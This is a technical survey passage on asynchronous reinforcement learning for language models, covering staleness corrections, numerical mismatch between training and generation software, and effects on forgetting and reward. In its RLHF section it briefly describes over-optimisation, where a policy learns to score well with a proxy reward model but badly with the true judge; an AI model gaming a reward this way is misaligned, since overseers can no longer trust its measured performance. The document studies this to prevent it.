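On the tool-use task, VCPO took about 42 hours on four GPUs to match the best synchronous score, which had taken about 105 hours. This 2.5-fold gain came partly from not having to wait, which made each step about 1.8 times as fast, and partly from needing 220 steps instead of 300. The reduction in steps is less certain, because AIME has only 30 questions and when one run matches another's score depends partly on chance.

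Truncation without VCPO's additions collapsed on this task at a lag of just 2. The answers were long, up to 12,288 tokens, and Huang and colleagues say that tool calls often produced text unlike anything the model had seen in training. Even with fresh data, r₀ was only 0.55, compared with 1 on the other two tasks, so the weights were already uneven before staleness made them more so.

On MATH, each of VCPO's two measures improved stability and accuracy by itself, and using both worked best. Huang and colleagues also tested whether a lower learning rate would be enough, which the experiments with *GAC* had left open. Cutting the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ made plain truncation more stable, but the model learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy than with VCPO. They reported only one lower rate, so a value in between might have done better.

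VCPO also remained stable with maximum lags of up to 128 updates and matched synchronous training. The Llama runs collapsed at a far smaller lag with the same learning rate, but 128 is only the maximum, and much of the data may have been fresher. The extra lag didn't save any time, because training speed had already stopped improving at a lag of 10. Longer tasks may need more lag to reach full speed. In timings from *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?*, also on a 7-billion-weight model, a maximum lag of 4 was enough for nearly full speed with short answers, but training fell further below full speed as answers grew longer.

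### SAT tightens the clipping range

The Staleness-Adaptive Trust Region (SAT), the method from *Stale but Stable*, keeps the clipping in PPO and GRPO but tightens the limit for tokens whose probabilities have changed most. It measures this change by the size of log ρ rather than the age of the answer, so a token from a recent version of the policy can count as stale if its probability has changed a lot.

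In each batch, SAT finds the value q that 90% of the tokens stay within. For a token beyond q, it multiplies the clipping range ε by

1 / ( 1 + (|log ρ| / q)² )

Suppose q is 0.05 and a token has a ratio of 1.105, so that log ρ is 0.1. The factor is 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2, and the upper limit falls from 1.2 to 1.04. If the token has a positive advantage, it no longer contributes to the update, whereas ordinary clipping would let its probability keep rising. SAT tightens the limit only in the direction in which the token has already moved. If the advantage is negative, the update would bring the probability back towards its old value, and SAT does not restrict it. SAT therefore has the weakness noted earlier in PPO's clipping, which puts no limit on the weight of a token with a large ratio and a negative advantage.

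The tests used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its weights for each token. The actors received new weights after every training step or after every eighth step, which the paper calls lags of 1 and 8. The scores are from AIME 2024, with eight attempts at each question. With "routing replay", training reuses the experts chosen during generation.

| Method | Score, lag 1 | Score, lag 8 |
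|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.3 | 30.2, later collapsed |
| GRPO with truncation | 31.6 | 31.5 |
| GRPO with SAT | 32.7 | 32.1 |
| GSPO | 32.3 | 31.5, later collapsed |
| GSPO with SAT | 34.2 | 32.7 |
| GSPO with routing replay | 34.0 | 33.1 |
| GSPO with routing replay and SAT | 35.8 | 34.8 |

SAT raised the score in every pairing, by 1.3 to 1.9 points. Each gain is small for a test with 30 questions, and each score comes from the run's best checkpoint, chosen on the same test. At lag 8, GRPO and GSPO collapsed after more than 400 steps, and adding SAT prevented this. Truncation and routing replay also prevented it, so the collapses alone don't show that SAT is better than simpler remedies.

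With GSPO, SAT works on the geometric-mean ratio, and all the tokens in an answer share one limit. The best results therefore come from a version that tightens the range for whole answers rather than individual tokens. The paper did not test VCPO, and its lags, model and answer lengths differ from those used by Huang and colleagues, so the two sets of scores cannot be used to rank the methods.

### Group-mass capping

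Truncation and masking treat each answer separately. Group-mass capping, developed by He and colleagues, instead limits the average of the whole-answer ratios in each group of answers to the same question. If the average exceeds the limit, which was 1.28 in their tests, the learner scales down all the ratios in the group by the same factor.

For the group with seven weights of 1 and one of 20, the average is 27/8, or about 3.4. The learner multiplies every weight by 1.28/3.4, or 0.38, which gives seven weights of 0.38 and one of 7.6. The relative weights don't change, so the effective sample size stays at 1.8. Group-mass capping therefore limits how far an extreme group can push the policy, but it doesn't stop one answer from dominating its group.

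He and colleagues chose this rule because of a bound on the bias that a correction introduces. The bound is proportional to the average weight the correction removes. In the example, capping the group removes 2.1 per answer, truncating each ratio at 1.28 removes 2.3, and masking removes 2.5. No rule that keeps the average within the limit can remove less than 2.1. The bound doesn't account for the directions of the gradients, which also affect the true bias.

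In a test with fixed delays, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B for 800 updates, with 64 answers per update. They compared group-mass capping with plain GRPO and with TIC-GRPO, which masks every answer whose whole-answer ratio exceeds 1.28. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 MATH problems. The untrained model scored 25.6%.

| Delay in updates | GRPO | TIC-GRPO | Group-mass capping |
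|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3 | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| 32 | 45.2 | 61.7 | 60.8 |
| 64 | 40.9 | 60.3 | 60.4 |
| 128 | 35.3 | 55.4 | 59.0 |
| 256 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 48.3 |
| 512 | 30.2 | 38.2 | 42.0 |

Both whole-answer methods tolerated delay far better than GRPO, and group-mass capping outperformed masking only at delays of 128 or more. Performance dropped at the longest delays partly because the queue starts out full of answers from the untrained model. With a delay of 512, the first 512 of the 800 updates train only on those answers.

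### Delays that grow with answer length

In a more realistic test, He and colleagues made the delay of each batch grow with the average length of its answers. An average of 300 tokens led to a delay of about 98 updates, and 600 tokens to about 195. The system kept every answer, including long ones that arrived late. The researchers' convergence proof assumes that an answer's delay is unrelated to its content. This setup breaks that assumption, so the experiment tests the method under conditions the proof does not cover.

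The table shows the percentage of correct answers averaged over six maths benchmarks. The mean delay was about 160 updates for the smallest model and 140 for the others.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.6 | 28.0 | 36.1 |
| GAC | 21.5 | 28.8 | 35.6 |
| VCPO | 38.8 | 33.6 | 43.6 |
| TIC-GRPO | 37.8 | 51.8 | 58.0 |
| Group-mass capping | 41.5 | 56.2 | 59.6 |
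| A-3PO | 45.3 | 54.7 | collapsed |

These scores are for answers sampled at random. When each model instead gave its single most likely answer, masking beat group-mass capping by 0.8 points on the 4-billion-weight model, and the two methods scored almost the same on the largest model.

VCPO did much worse here than in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, but the conditions were also harder. The average lag was longer than the maximum of 128 in their tests, and each update used only 64 answers. Huang and colleagues had used such small batches only on GSM8K, where VCPO stayed stable but the lag was at most 12. *GAC* had likewise tested its method only up to a lag of 32. The settings that He and colleagues list for VCPO omit the truncation limit, which matters a great deal if a few answers dominate.

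Masking whole answers worked well for He and colleagues, but it removed almost all the data in the GSM8K tests. One possible reason for the difference is that TIC-GRPO drops only ratios that are too high. When data is very stale, most whole-answer ratios are well below 1 (the median is 0.29 in the simple model for 1,000 tokens), and a few huge ones bring the average back up. A rule that also sets a lower limit could therefore drop most of the batch.

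A-3PO, the faster form of decoupled PPO mentioned earlier, uses separate ratios for each token. Its estimate of the proximal policy is closer to the current policy when the data is older, so clipping has little effect on very old data. Nothing limits the ratio that corrects for where the data came from. These looser constraints seem to have helped on Qwen3-1.7B, where A-3PO had the best score of all. On Qwen3-8B it learned quickly at first, but its reward fell to almost zero after about 430 updates.

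### Do whole-answer ratios win with large batches?

According to *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?*, whole-answer ratios become the better choice as batches grow, because a larger batch averages out their noise but cannot remove the bias of token ratios. The main evidence is a simulation in which a policy writes a string of zeros and ones and succeeds if enough digits are ones. With 1,024-digit strings, whole-answer ratios did badly in small batches but matched synchronous training in large ones, even at very long lags. Token ratios and geometric means did worse as the lag grew, whatever the batch size.

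The post also describes a few training runs with language models. With a batch size of 32, runs using truncated whole-answer ratios collapsed even earlier than runs using truncated token ratios. With whole-answer ratios, training matched synchronous training at a batch size of 64 and exceeded it at 128, while runs using token ratios still collapsed. The post has not been peer reviewed.

The example with methods A and B shows that the argument about bias is sound, but the practical claim is weaker. Huang and colleagues truncated whole-answer ratios in much larger batches, of 512 answers on MATH and 2,048 on the tool-use task, and training still collapsed until they added VCPO's other measures. In the tests by He and colleagues, whole-answer methods did well with only 64 answers per update. Their ratios had much tighter limits, of 1.28 instead of 8, which suggests that the limit can matter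 more than the batch size. GRPO's poor scores in the same tests may not be due to its token ratios, because GRPO also puts no upper limit on ratios with negative advantages.

He and colleagues also varied the number of answers per question, at a delay of 128 updates. After 200 updates, group-mass capping trailed masking by 1.1 points with groups of 4 but led by 3.8 points with groups of 8 and by 7.1 with groups of 32. This supports their theory that group-mass capping becomes less biased as groups grow. By the end of training, however, the lead with groups of 32 had shrunk to 1.4 points. Both methods use whole-answer ratios, so the test cannot show whether token ratios would have done worse.

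According to the blog post, the batch size at which whole-answer ratios become the better choice also rises with the length of the answers. In the simple model with independent tokens, it rises exponentially. If answers grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, keeping the noise the same would require a batch about 1,800 times as large. Developers therefore have to limit the ratios for long answers, which brings back some of the bias that whole-answer ratios were meant to avoid.

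## When the same weights give different probabilities

If the actors and the learner have the same weights, every importance ratio should be 1. But the program that generates a language model's answers and the one that computes the gradients calculate slightly different probabilities from identical weights. This training-inference mismatch makes the data off-policy even at zero staleness, so a staleness cap like AReaL's cannot remove it.

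### One token in two programs

Generation software such as vLLM writes one token at a time, while training software such as FSDP processes a finished answer all at once. Both usually calculate in BF16, a 16-bit number format with two to three digits of precision, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078.

With such coarse rounding, the order of additions affects the result. Suppose a program adds 0.003 to 1 and then adds another 0.003. Each sum rounds back to 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.006, which added to 1 rounds to 1.0078. The order depends on the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU. Some kernels also change the order depending on how many answers they process at once, so even the generation software can give the same text different probabilities at different times.

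BF16's rounding steps are larger for larger numbers, and between 16 and 32 they are 0.125. Suppose the model is choosing between tokens A and B, and the probability of each is proportional to e raised to its score. The generation software and the training software both give B a score of exactly 20. A's score falls almost halfway between 20 and 20.125, and because of tiny differences in earlier rounding, the generation software rounds it to 20.125 and the training software rounds it to 20. The generation software then gives A a probability of 53.1%, and the training software gives it 50%. If the actor chooses A, the importance ratio is 0.5/0.531, or about 0.94, although no weight has changed.

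Now suppose A and B are equally good, and answers that contain either one have an advantage of +1 because an earlier step already put them on the right track. If the actor chose each token half the time, the pushes towards A and B would cancel out. Because it chooses A slightly more often, the average update makes A more likely even though A is no better than B. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call this average push the drift. If the programs keep differing in the same direction, the drift adds up.

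*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports an example in which Qwen3-8B wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The training and generation software gave nearly the same probabilities for most of these tokens. But at "that", the generation software ranked "that" first, while the training software gave a probability of 56% to a colon followed by line breaks. In training runs with a smaller model, the two programs' probabilities for a token differed little on average, but the largest difference in a batch could be a factor of about 2.7.

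### When the programs choose different experts

In mixture-of-experts models, a rounding error can lead to a much larger difference. At each layer, a router scores the experts, which are separate parts of the network, and selects only the few with the highest scores. *Miles v0.1* (2026) gives the example of a token sent to experts 2 and 7 during generation. If rounding raises expert 5's score just above expert 7's during training, the training software calculates the token's probability with partly different weights.

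In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that in Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, a small mixture-of-experts model, the two programs chose different sets of experts at an average of 3.7 of the 24 layers. The programs agreed at every layer for only 8% of the tokens.

In the mixture-of-experts model, the programs' probabilities for the most likely candidate tokens differed by a factor of more than about 1.65 in 9.9% of cases. The figure was 0.003% in a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Within the mixture-of-experts model, the figure was 4.5% where the programs agreed on all experts and 18.5% where they disagreed at seven or more layers.

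Choosing different experts for the current token therefore explains only part of the gap between the models. Yu and colleagues suggest that differences at earlier tokens may carry over, because the calculation for each token uses the results from the earlier ones.

### A reference without mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces VeXact, a generation program whose probabilities match the training software's exactly, to measure how much harm the mismatch does. Both programs use the same model code and the same kernels. The kernels are also batch-invariant, meaning the order of additions stays fixed however many answers the GPU processes at once. This makes them somewhat slower, because they can no longer choose the fastest order for each batch.

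The first comparison used REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, with one update per batch, so none of the data was stale. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, training with vLLM improved at first but deteriorated after step 280. The training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and the score on AIME 2024 problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, training remained stable, and the reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score 0.534. Training a dense model, Qwen3-1.7B, was also much more stable with VeXact.

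The second comparison trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, which needs the old probability of each token for its importance ratio. With vLLM, there are two ways to get it:

- The training software can recalculate it with the old weights. In these runs, the reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after about 1,665 steps.
- The learner can use the probability that the generation software recorded. The reward then fell to about 0.4 and stayed above zero.

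With VeXact, the reward stayed at about 0.93. The researchers also found VeXact more stable with a Llama model, another set of maths problems and two more random seeds.

Recalculation hides the mismatch. In the example with tokens A and B, it would give A a ratio of 0.5/0.5 = 1 at the start of the update instead of the correct 0.94. Using the recorded probability gives the correct ratio, but the learner still computes the gradient from the training software's probabilities. An update can therefore improve the policy as computed by the training software without improving the text produced by the generation software. In a short test on school maths problems, 17.3% of token probabilities moved the wrong way after an update (for instance, falling when the advantage was positive), compared with none when using VeXact.

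Corrections that left the mismatch in place could perform nearly as well as VeXact. The most successful combination capped the ratio between the two programs' probabilities for each token and dropped whole answers in which those probabilities differed too much. But developers have little to guide them in setting these limits without a mismatch-free run for comparison.

### Comparing the remedies

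The main remedies either reduce the mismatch or limit its effect on training. The results in the table come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Remedy | Effect on the mismatch | Result in training | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | About 24 times smaller over whole answers | 99% accuracy on training problems, against peaks of 73% and 84% for GRPO in BF16 | Smaller range of numbers |
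| Replaying expert choices | About 38% smaller | Same reward curve | Steps 1.9% to 32% longer |
| Batch-invariant kernels with shared model code | None left | Collapses disappeared | Slower generation |
| IcePop | Unchanged, but drops extreme tokens | Average scores 0.7 to 3.2 points higher than without correction | Some lost data |

FP16 also uses 16 bits, but its rounding steps are eight times finer than BF16's. In the addition example, both orders then give about 1.0059. But FP16 cannot represent numbers above about 66,000, and it rounds very small gradients to zero. Training software usually avoids this rounding to zero by multiplying the training objective by a large number, then dividing the gradients by the same number.

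In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,460 maths problems that a small model could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound method should eventually learn to solve almost all of them. In BF16, GRPO collapsed in both training systems they tried, and capping token ratios only delayed the collapse. Masking whole answers prevented collapse but reached only 95% accuracy on these problems and 34% on AIME 2024, compared with 99% and 39% in FP16. Training in BF16 and generating with 32-bit numbers was also stable, but generation took nearly three times as long.

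Replaying expert choices, or R3, makes the training software use the experts chosen during generation. The training software still calculates how much weight each chosen expert gets, so the router can keep learning (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*). The records of these choices are large, at about 15 megabytes for a 10,000-token answer from a model with 48 layers and eight active experts in each.

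*Relax* (2026) reports that R3 reduced the mismatch on Qwen3-30B-A3B without changing the reward curve. R3 made each step 32% longer in verl but only 1.9% longer in Relax, the paper's own system. *Miles v0.1* suggests that R3 may do little in asynchronous training, where staleness and other differences remain. In *Stale but Stable*, however, R3 prevented a late collapse on stale data.

IcePop drops every token whose ratio between the two programs falls outside a fixed interval. INTELLECT-3's token masking has the same form. Yu and colleagues point out that the ratio also depends on how confident the model is:

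k = p + (1 − p)d

Here k is the ratio, p is the training software's probability for the token, and d is the training software's odds for the token, p/(1 − p), divided by the generation software's odds. If d is 3, the ratio is 2 when p is 50% but only 1.02 when p is 99%. A fixed limit on the ratio therefore mainly affects tokens the model is uncertain about.

Their alternative, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), caps d instead. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school maths problems and tested them on five benchmarks, with three runs for each method. The table shows average scores in percent.

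| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Capping token ratios at 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

CIS had the highest average on every model, but led IcePop by less than a point. FP16 helped far less than in the experiments by Qi and colleagues, who also saw gains on a mixture-of-experts model. Part of the reason may be that uncorrected training still improved all three models here, so there was less instability to fix.

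### A numerical fault or an optimisation problem?

Qi and colleagues call floating-point precision the root cause of the mismatch. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Precision* that it is an optimisation problem. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, accuracy collapsed after about 300 steps as the mismatch rose. Cutting the learning rate to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch low, which would be odd if the mismatch were just a constant rounding error. They suspect that large updates move the weights into regions where small numerical differences have larger effects. A run in FP16 collapsed much like the one in BF16.

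Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to lower the learning rate on a schedule set by when answers suddenly get longer. Around step 110, the average answer tripled in length within a few steps. They prove a bound on the gradient error caused by the mismatch. The bound grows with the square of the answer length, so tripling the length makes it nine times as large. Their schedule halves the learning rate at intervals of about 1.8 times the number of steps before the jump in length, until the rate reaches a tenth of its original value.

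For the 4-billion-weight model, an interval of 204 steps prevented collapse, and an interval of 250 only delayed it. For an 8-billion-weight model, whose answers lengthened around step 90, an interval of 160 worked best. The factor of 1.8 comes from these two closely related models and may not suit other models.

Removing the mismatch was enough to prevent the collapses in the VeXact experiments, which strongly supports the numerical side on that point. If the same holds for the runs in *Beyond Precision*, a lower learning rate prevents collapse by limiting the damage from the mismatch. The collapse in FP16 does not rule this out, because FP16 leaves some mismatch that could grow. But the VeXact experiments did not vary the learning rate, so they can't show why the mismatch grows during training. Repeating the collapsing run from *Beyond Precision* with VeXact would be a direct test.

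The measurements by Yu and colleagues also support a numerical origin, since the mismatch was present in models before any reinforcement learning. But they suggest that precision does not fully explain the mismatch in mixture-of-experts models, where the choice of experts also matters. Yu and colleagues did not track the mismatch over a training run, so their measurements do not test the claim that optimisation makes it grow.

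Li, Zhou and Lan tracked the numerical difference on two small models whose actors used FP8, an even coarser 8-bit format. It stayed at about 2% per token. In separate runs where the actors kept their initial weights, the difference caused by staleness grew about a hundredfold. The steady numerical difference seems to contradict *Beyond Precision*, but the runs lasted only 40 steps, and Zhang and colleagues saw the mismatch rise after about 300.

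The two kinds of error also needed different corrections. Subtracting the drift from each update brought training with FP8 actors to 46.5% accuracy on arithmetic puzzles, the same as on-policy training. With stale actors, the same correction reached only 12.2%, and adding capped importance ratios raised accuracy to 32.0%.

The evidence suggests that differences in rounding and in which experts are chosen create the mismatch, while the learning rate affects how much harm it does and perhaps how much it grows.

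### The policy that users meet

Training optimises the probabilities computed by the training software, but users receive text from the generation software. Qi and colleagues call the resulting difference in performance the deployment gap. Importance ratios can correct the gradient, but they do not make the two programs' policies the same.

A different number format doesn't necessarily change a model's average ability. When Qi and colleagues ran one small model in BF16, FP16 and 32-bit format, it scored 29.9%, 30.9% and 28.4% on AIME 2024. Individual answers can still change, because a different token early on, such as a colon instead of "that", changes the text that the rest of the answer builds on. The gap between the probabilities can also widen if a company serves the model in FP8 to save money.

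Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy*, propose limiting the gap during training. Their method changes each token's advantage to

A − λ |p_train − p_gen|

where p_train and p_gen are the two programs' probabilities for the token. The weight λ rises when the average gap in a batch exceeds a tolerance and falls when it is smaller. For Qwen3-8B, the tolerance was 0.0037, or 0.37 percentage points. A constant penalty without a tolerance slowed early learning and led to a lower final score. The penalty does not pull the two probabilities together directly. It makes the model less likely to write tokens on which the programs disagree.

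| Model and generation format | GRPO | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, BF16 | 67.3 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, BF16 | 69.0 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, FP8 | 64.7 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, FP8 | 65.2 | 67.7 |

These are average scores on six maths benchmarks, in percent. Qwen3-8B scored between 68.6 and 70.7 in BF16 with other penalty settings, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but every setting beat GRPO.

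Liu and colleagues did not test whether the penalty also preserves safety training. Whether a model refuses a harmful request could depend on a close choice between two tokens, like the one between "that" and the colon. Safety tests are therefore more reliable if they use the generation software and number format that users will get.

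## What asynchronous training does to learned behaviour

Training on stale data can remain stable and still produce a model that behaves differently from one trained on fresh data. The model might, for example, exploit flaws in the reward more or retain less of what it learned earlier.

### Summaries judged by two reward models

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward in RLHF usually comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

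Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a policy to summarise Reddit posts. In place of human judges, they used a reward model with 6.7 billion weights, the gold model, to label which of two summaries was better. They trained a proxy reward model with 410 million weights on these labels, then trained the policy only on the proxy's scores. Finally, they used the gold model to compare the policy's summaries with ones written by people. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the gold model rated the policy's summary higher. A policy can learn to write summaries that score well with the proxy and badly with the gold model, a form of reward hacking called over-optimisation.

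To limit it, RLHF uses the same kind of penalty as GRPO for drifting from the original model, π₀. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E_π [ log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) ]

where x is the prompt and y the answer. It is 0 if the two models give every answer the same probability. For the policy that went from choosing left 80% of the time to choosing it half the time, it is 0.22. Noukhovitch and colleagues estimated this drift from how unlikely the original model found the new summaries.

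The experiments controlled staleness by generating N batches of 512 summaries with one version of the policy and then making N updates, as conventional training did in the PipelineRL comparison. Every run had 256 updates, so at N = 64 the policy generated new summaries only four times.

With PPO, the win rate fell as N rose, although N = 1 and N = 2 gave similar results. But when Noukhovitch and colleagues plotted win rate against drift, the runs for all values of N fell on roughly the same curve, so staler data didn't make the policy drift further for a given win rate. In this test, stale data mostly slowed learning, with no sign that it encouraged over-optimisation.

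The choice of algorithm mattered a great deal. PPO was best on fresh data but lost much of its performance on stale data, as did RLOO, a simpler method without a value network. Online DPO held up best and was the only method that still learned reasonably well at N = 64. It samples two summaries, lets the reward model pick the better one (y₊) and the worse one (y₋), and maximises

log σ( β [ log π(y₊)/π₀(y₊) − log π(y₋)/π₀(y₋) ] )

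where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and β sets how strongly the original model holds the policy back. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the comparison between two answers makes the method robust, since simply imitating the better of two summaries did not work nearly as well on stale data. The formula also weakens the push from a pair that the policy already ranks correctly. If the term inside σ has grown from 0 to 3, the gradient's weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.05, however old the pair is.

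Larger policies were more tolerant of stale data. With online DPO, a policy with 410 million weights ended far from the best combination of win rate and drift at N = 16 and N = 32, while one with 2.8 billion weights came close to it even at N = 64. A larger reward model reduced over-optimisation but did not make the policy more tolerant of stale data.

In truly asynchronous runs, the learner trained on data from one step earlier. The table compares these runs with synchronous ones on two further tasks, training a chatbot with 8 billion weights and a maths model with 1 billion.

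| Measure | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, win rate against human answers | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| Chatbot, average length of answers in tokens | 286 | 291 |
| Maths, correct answers | 52.2% | 52.6% |
| Maths, training time in minutes | 218 | 129 |

Drift was also about the same on both tasks. Other ways of saving time did change the trade-off between win rate and drift. Making two or three updates on each batch gave the smaller policies a higher win rate for the same number of summaries, but they drifted further. Generating four summaries and training on only the best and worst made training 2.5 times as fast as the synchronous version, but with more drift at the same win rate.

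### Why on-policy training forgets less

Drift matters partly because a model that learns a new task can lose older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 on maths, science questions and tool use. They compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce answers from a fixed dataset. As accuracy on the new task rose, GRPO left scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them.

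The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the new model π, KL(π₀ ‖ π), measured on the new task. This version of KL averages over the original model's answers instead of the new model's. In a small image-recognition experiment, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. With language models, it explained 71%.

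On-policy data keeps this drift small because the model can only reinforce answers it already gives. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the model gives the first 40% of the time, the second 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Keeping only its correct answers produces a policy that gives the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. The KL from the original, now averaged over the new policy's answers, is log 2, or 0.69. Training on a supervised dataset that contains only the second answer also produces perfect accuracy, but the KL is log 10, or 2.3. No perfectly accurate policy can have a KL below 0.69 here. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradients find the perfectly accurate policy with the smallest KL in this direction.

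Another experiment tested whether reinforcement learning forgets less because it learns from wrong answers. On science questions, a method that used only the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while one that used wrong answers from another model behaved like supervised fine-tuning. In the image experiment, training on a supervised dataset designed to minimise drift caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

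### Stale data and forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues did not study online off-policy algorithms, which include asynchronous training. One can infer that slightly stale data keeps most of the benefit of on-policy training, since it comes from a version of the model close to the current one. The PPO results on summaries fit this, but those runs penalised drift and measured it rather than the loss of other abilities.

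*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a test by varying how fresh the data was in supervised fine-tuning. Training on answers from the initial model caused considerable forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the dataset reduced forgetting substantially, even though the answers grew stale during the pass. Chen and colleagues suggest that asynchronously generated data could also reduce forgetting.

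Their tests for forgetting included two on safety, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but they measured forgetting as the average drop across all tasks except the one trained on. When the training task is instruction following, five others remain, so a 10-point loss on one safety test would add only 2 points to the average drop. The average is therefore a poor measure of whether safety training survives.

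The learning rate may affect forgetting more than the source of the data does. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) examined distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities. Average performance outside the training task changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at a low learning rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a higher one. At equal learning rates, off-policy training usually caused slightly less forgetting than on-policy training. If this carries over to reinforcement learning, an asynchronous run could forget less simply because its engineers lowered the learning rate to keep it stable.

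Drift on the new task may also be the wrong thing to monitor. *RL Forgets!* (2026) proves a limit on how much reward a model can lose on an earlier task, based on the KL measured on text from that task. Staying close to the original model on the current task therefore protects an earlier one only if the two kinds of data are similar enough. A model trained on maths could stay close to the original on maths problems while its responses to harmful requests change, though this is an inference, as the proof does not specifically address safety training.

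Old data can help a learner retain earlier skills. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three algorithms on a series of control tasks and found that off-policy methods forgot less because they replayed stored experience, though replay only delayed the forgetting. An asynchronous system for language models would probably not benefit in this way, because its queue holds only recent answers to the current problems.

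Staleness changes at least one aspect of behaviour besides reward. *BAPO* (2025) reports that under GRPO, entropy fell faster when the training data was older. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its choices. A model that uses two equally good methods half the time each has an entropy of 0.69, and one that uses the first method 95% of the time has an entropy of 0.20. Both would be equally accurate, but the second would rarely try the other method.

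### When the choice of data changes the reward

An asynchronous system also affects behaviour through the answers it discards. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that making rollouts more efficient changes either the distribution of the training data or the information available to the update. Filtering out answers can even reverse what training rewards.

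Let k(y) be the probability that answer y survives the filter. If the system calculates advantages before filtering, the average update is

E_π [ k(y) A(y) ∇ log π(y) ]

which is the update the learner would make with no filter and an advantage of k(y)A(y). An answer that the system always discards has an effective advantage of 0, the same as an average answer. Discarding thus denies good answers their credit and spares bad ones their penalty.

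Suppose a model uses methods A and B equally often. A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%, so the average reward is 0.55, and the advantages are +0.05 for A and −0.05 for B. Now suppose B's failures tend to be long, so the system discards 60% of them as too old. B's effective advantage becomes 0.5 × 0.45 − 0.2 × 0.55, or about +0.12. Training now favours B, the worse method, much as discarding interrupted steps could teach a car that a dangerous bend was safe. The average reward of the remaining answers also rises from 0.55 to about 0.65, although the policy has not changed.

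If late answers are as likely to be right as others, the filter weakens the learning signal for long answers without changing its sign. This holds only if the learner subtracts an average from the rewards. With raw rewards of 1 and 0, a discarded answer counts the same as a wrong one. A long method that works 80% of the time but loses three quarters of its answers to the filter earns 0.2 on average, so training would favour a short method that works 40% of the time.

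A system can favour short answers even if it never discards any, because short answers finish first and dominate the first batches. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, warns that the learner may then learn a false link between length and reward. The model's developers generated several batches' worth of answers before the first update so that long ones had time to finish. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the same bias and a different remedy, which is to discard some of the short answers that finish early. The system can also limit how many questions from each dataset it works on at once.

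Solar Open 2 keeps a partly stale answer only if it has a minimum share of fresh tokens. If the minimum were 50%, a 10,000-token answer with 4,000 stale tokens would stay in the batch, but the learner would train only on the last 6,000. This saves long answers that a stricter filter would discard. However, a model often chooses its approach near the beginning of an answer, so the learner may get less feedback on that choice in long answers than in short ones.

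### Composer and the discarded tool calls

The effect of discarded data has already appeared in a commercial product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the software company Cursor trains its programming model, Composer, on live sessions with users.

Each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and turns the users' responses into rewards. The company then updates the weights, runs a set of tests, and releases the new version if it finds no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues say that off-policy training would make learning harder and increase the risk of over-optimisation, but they don't report a comparison between on-policy and off-policy training.

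The company reports that in a test that gave different versions to different users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

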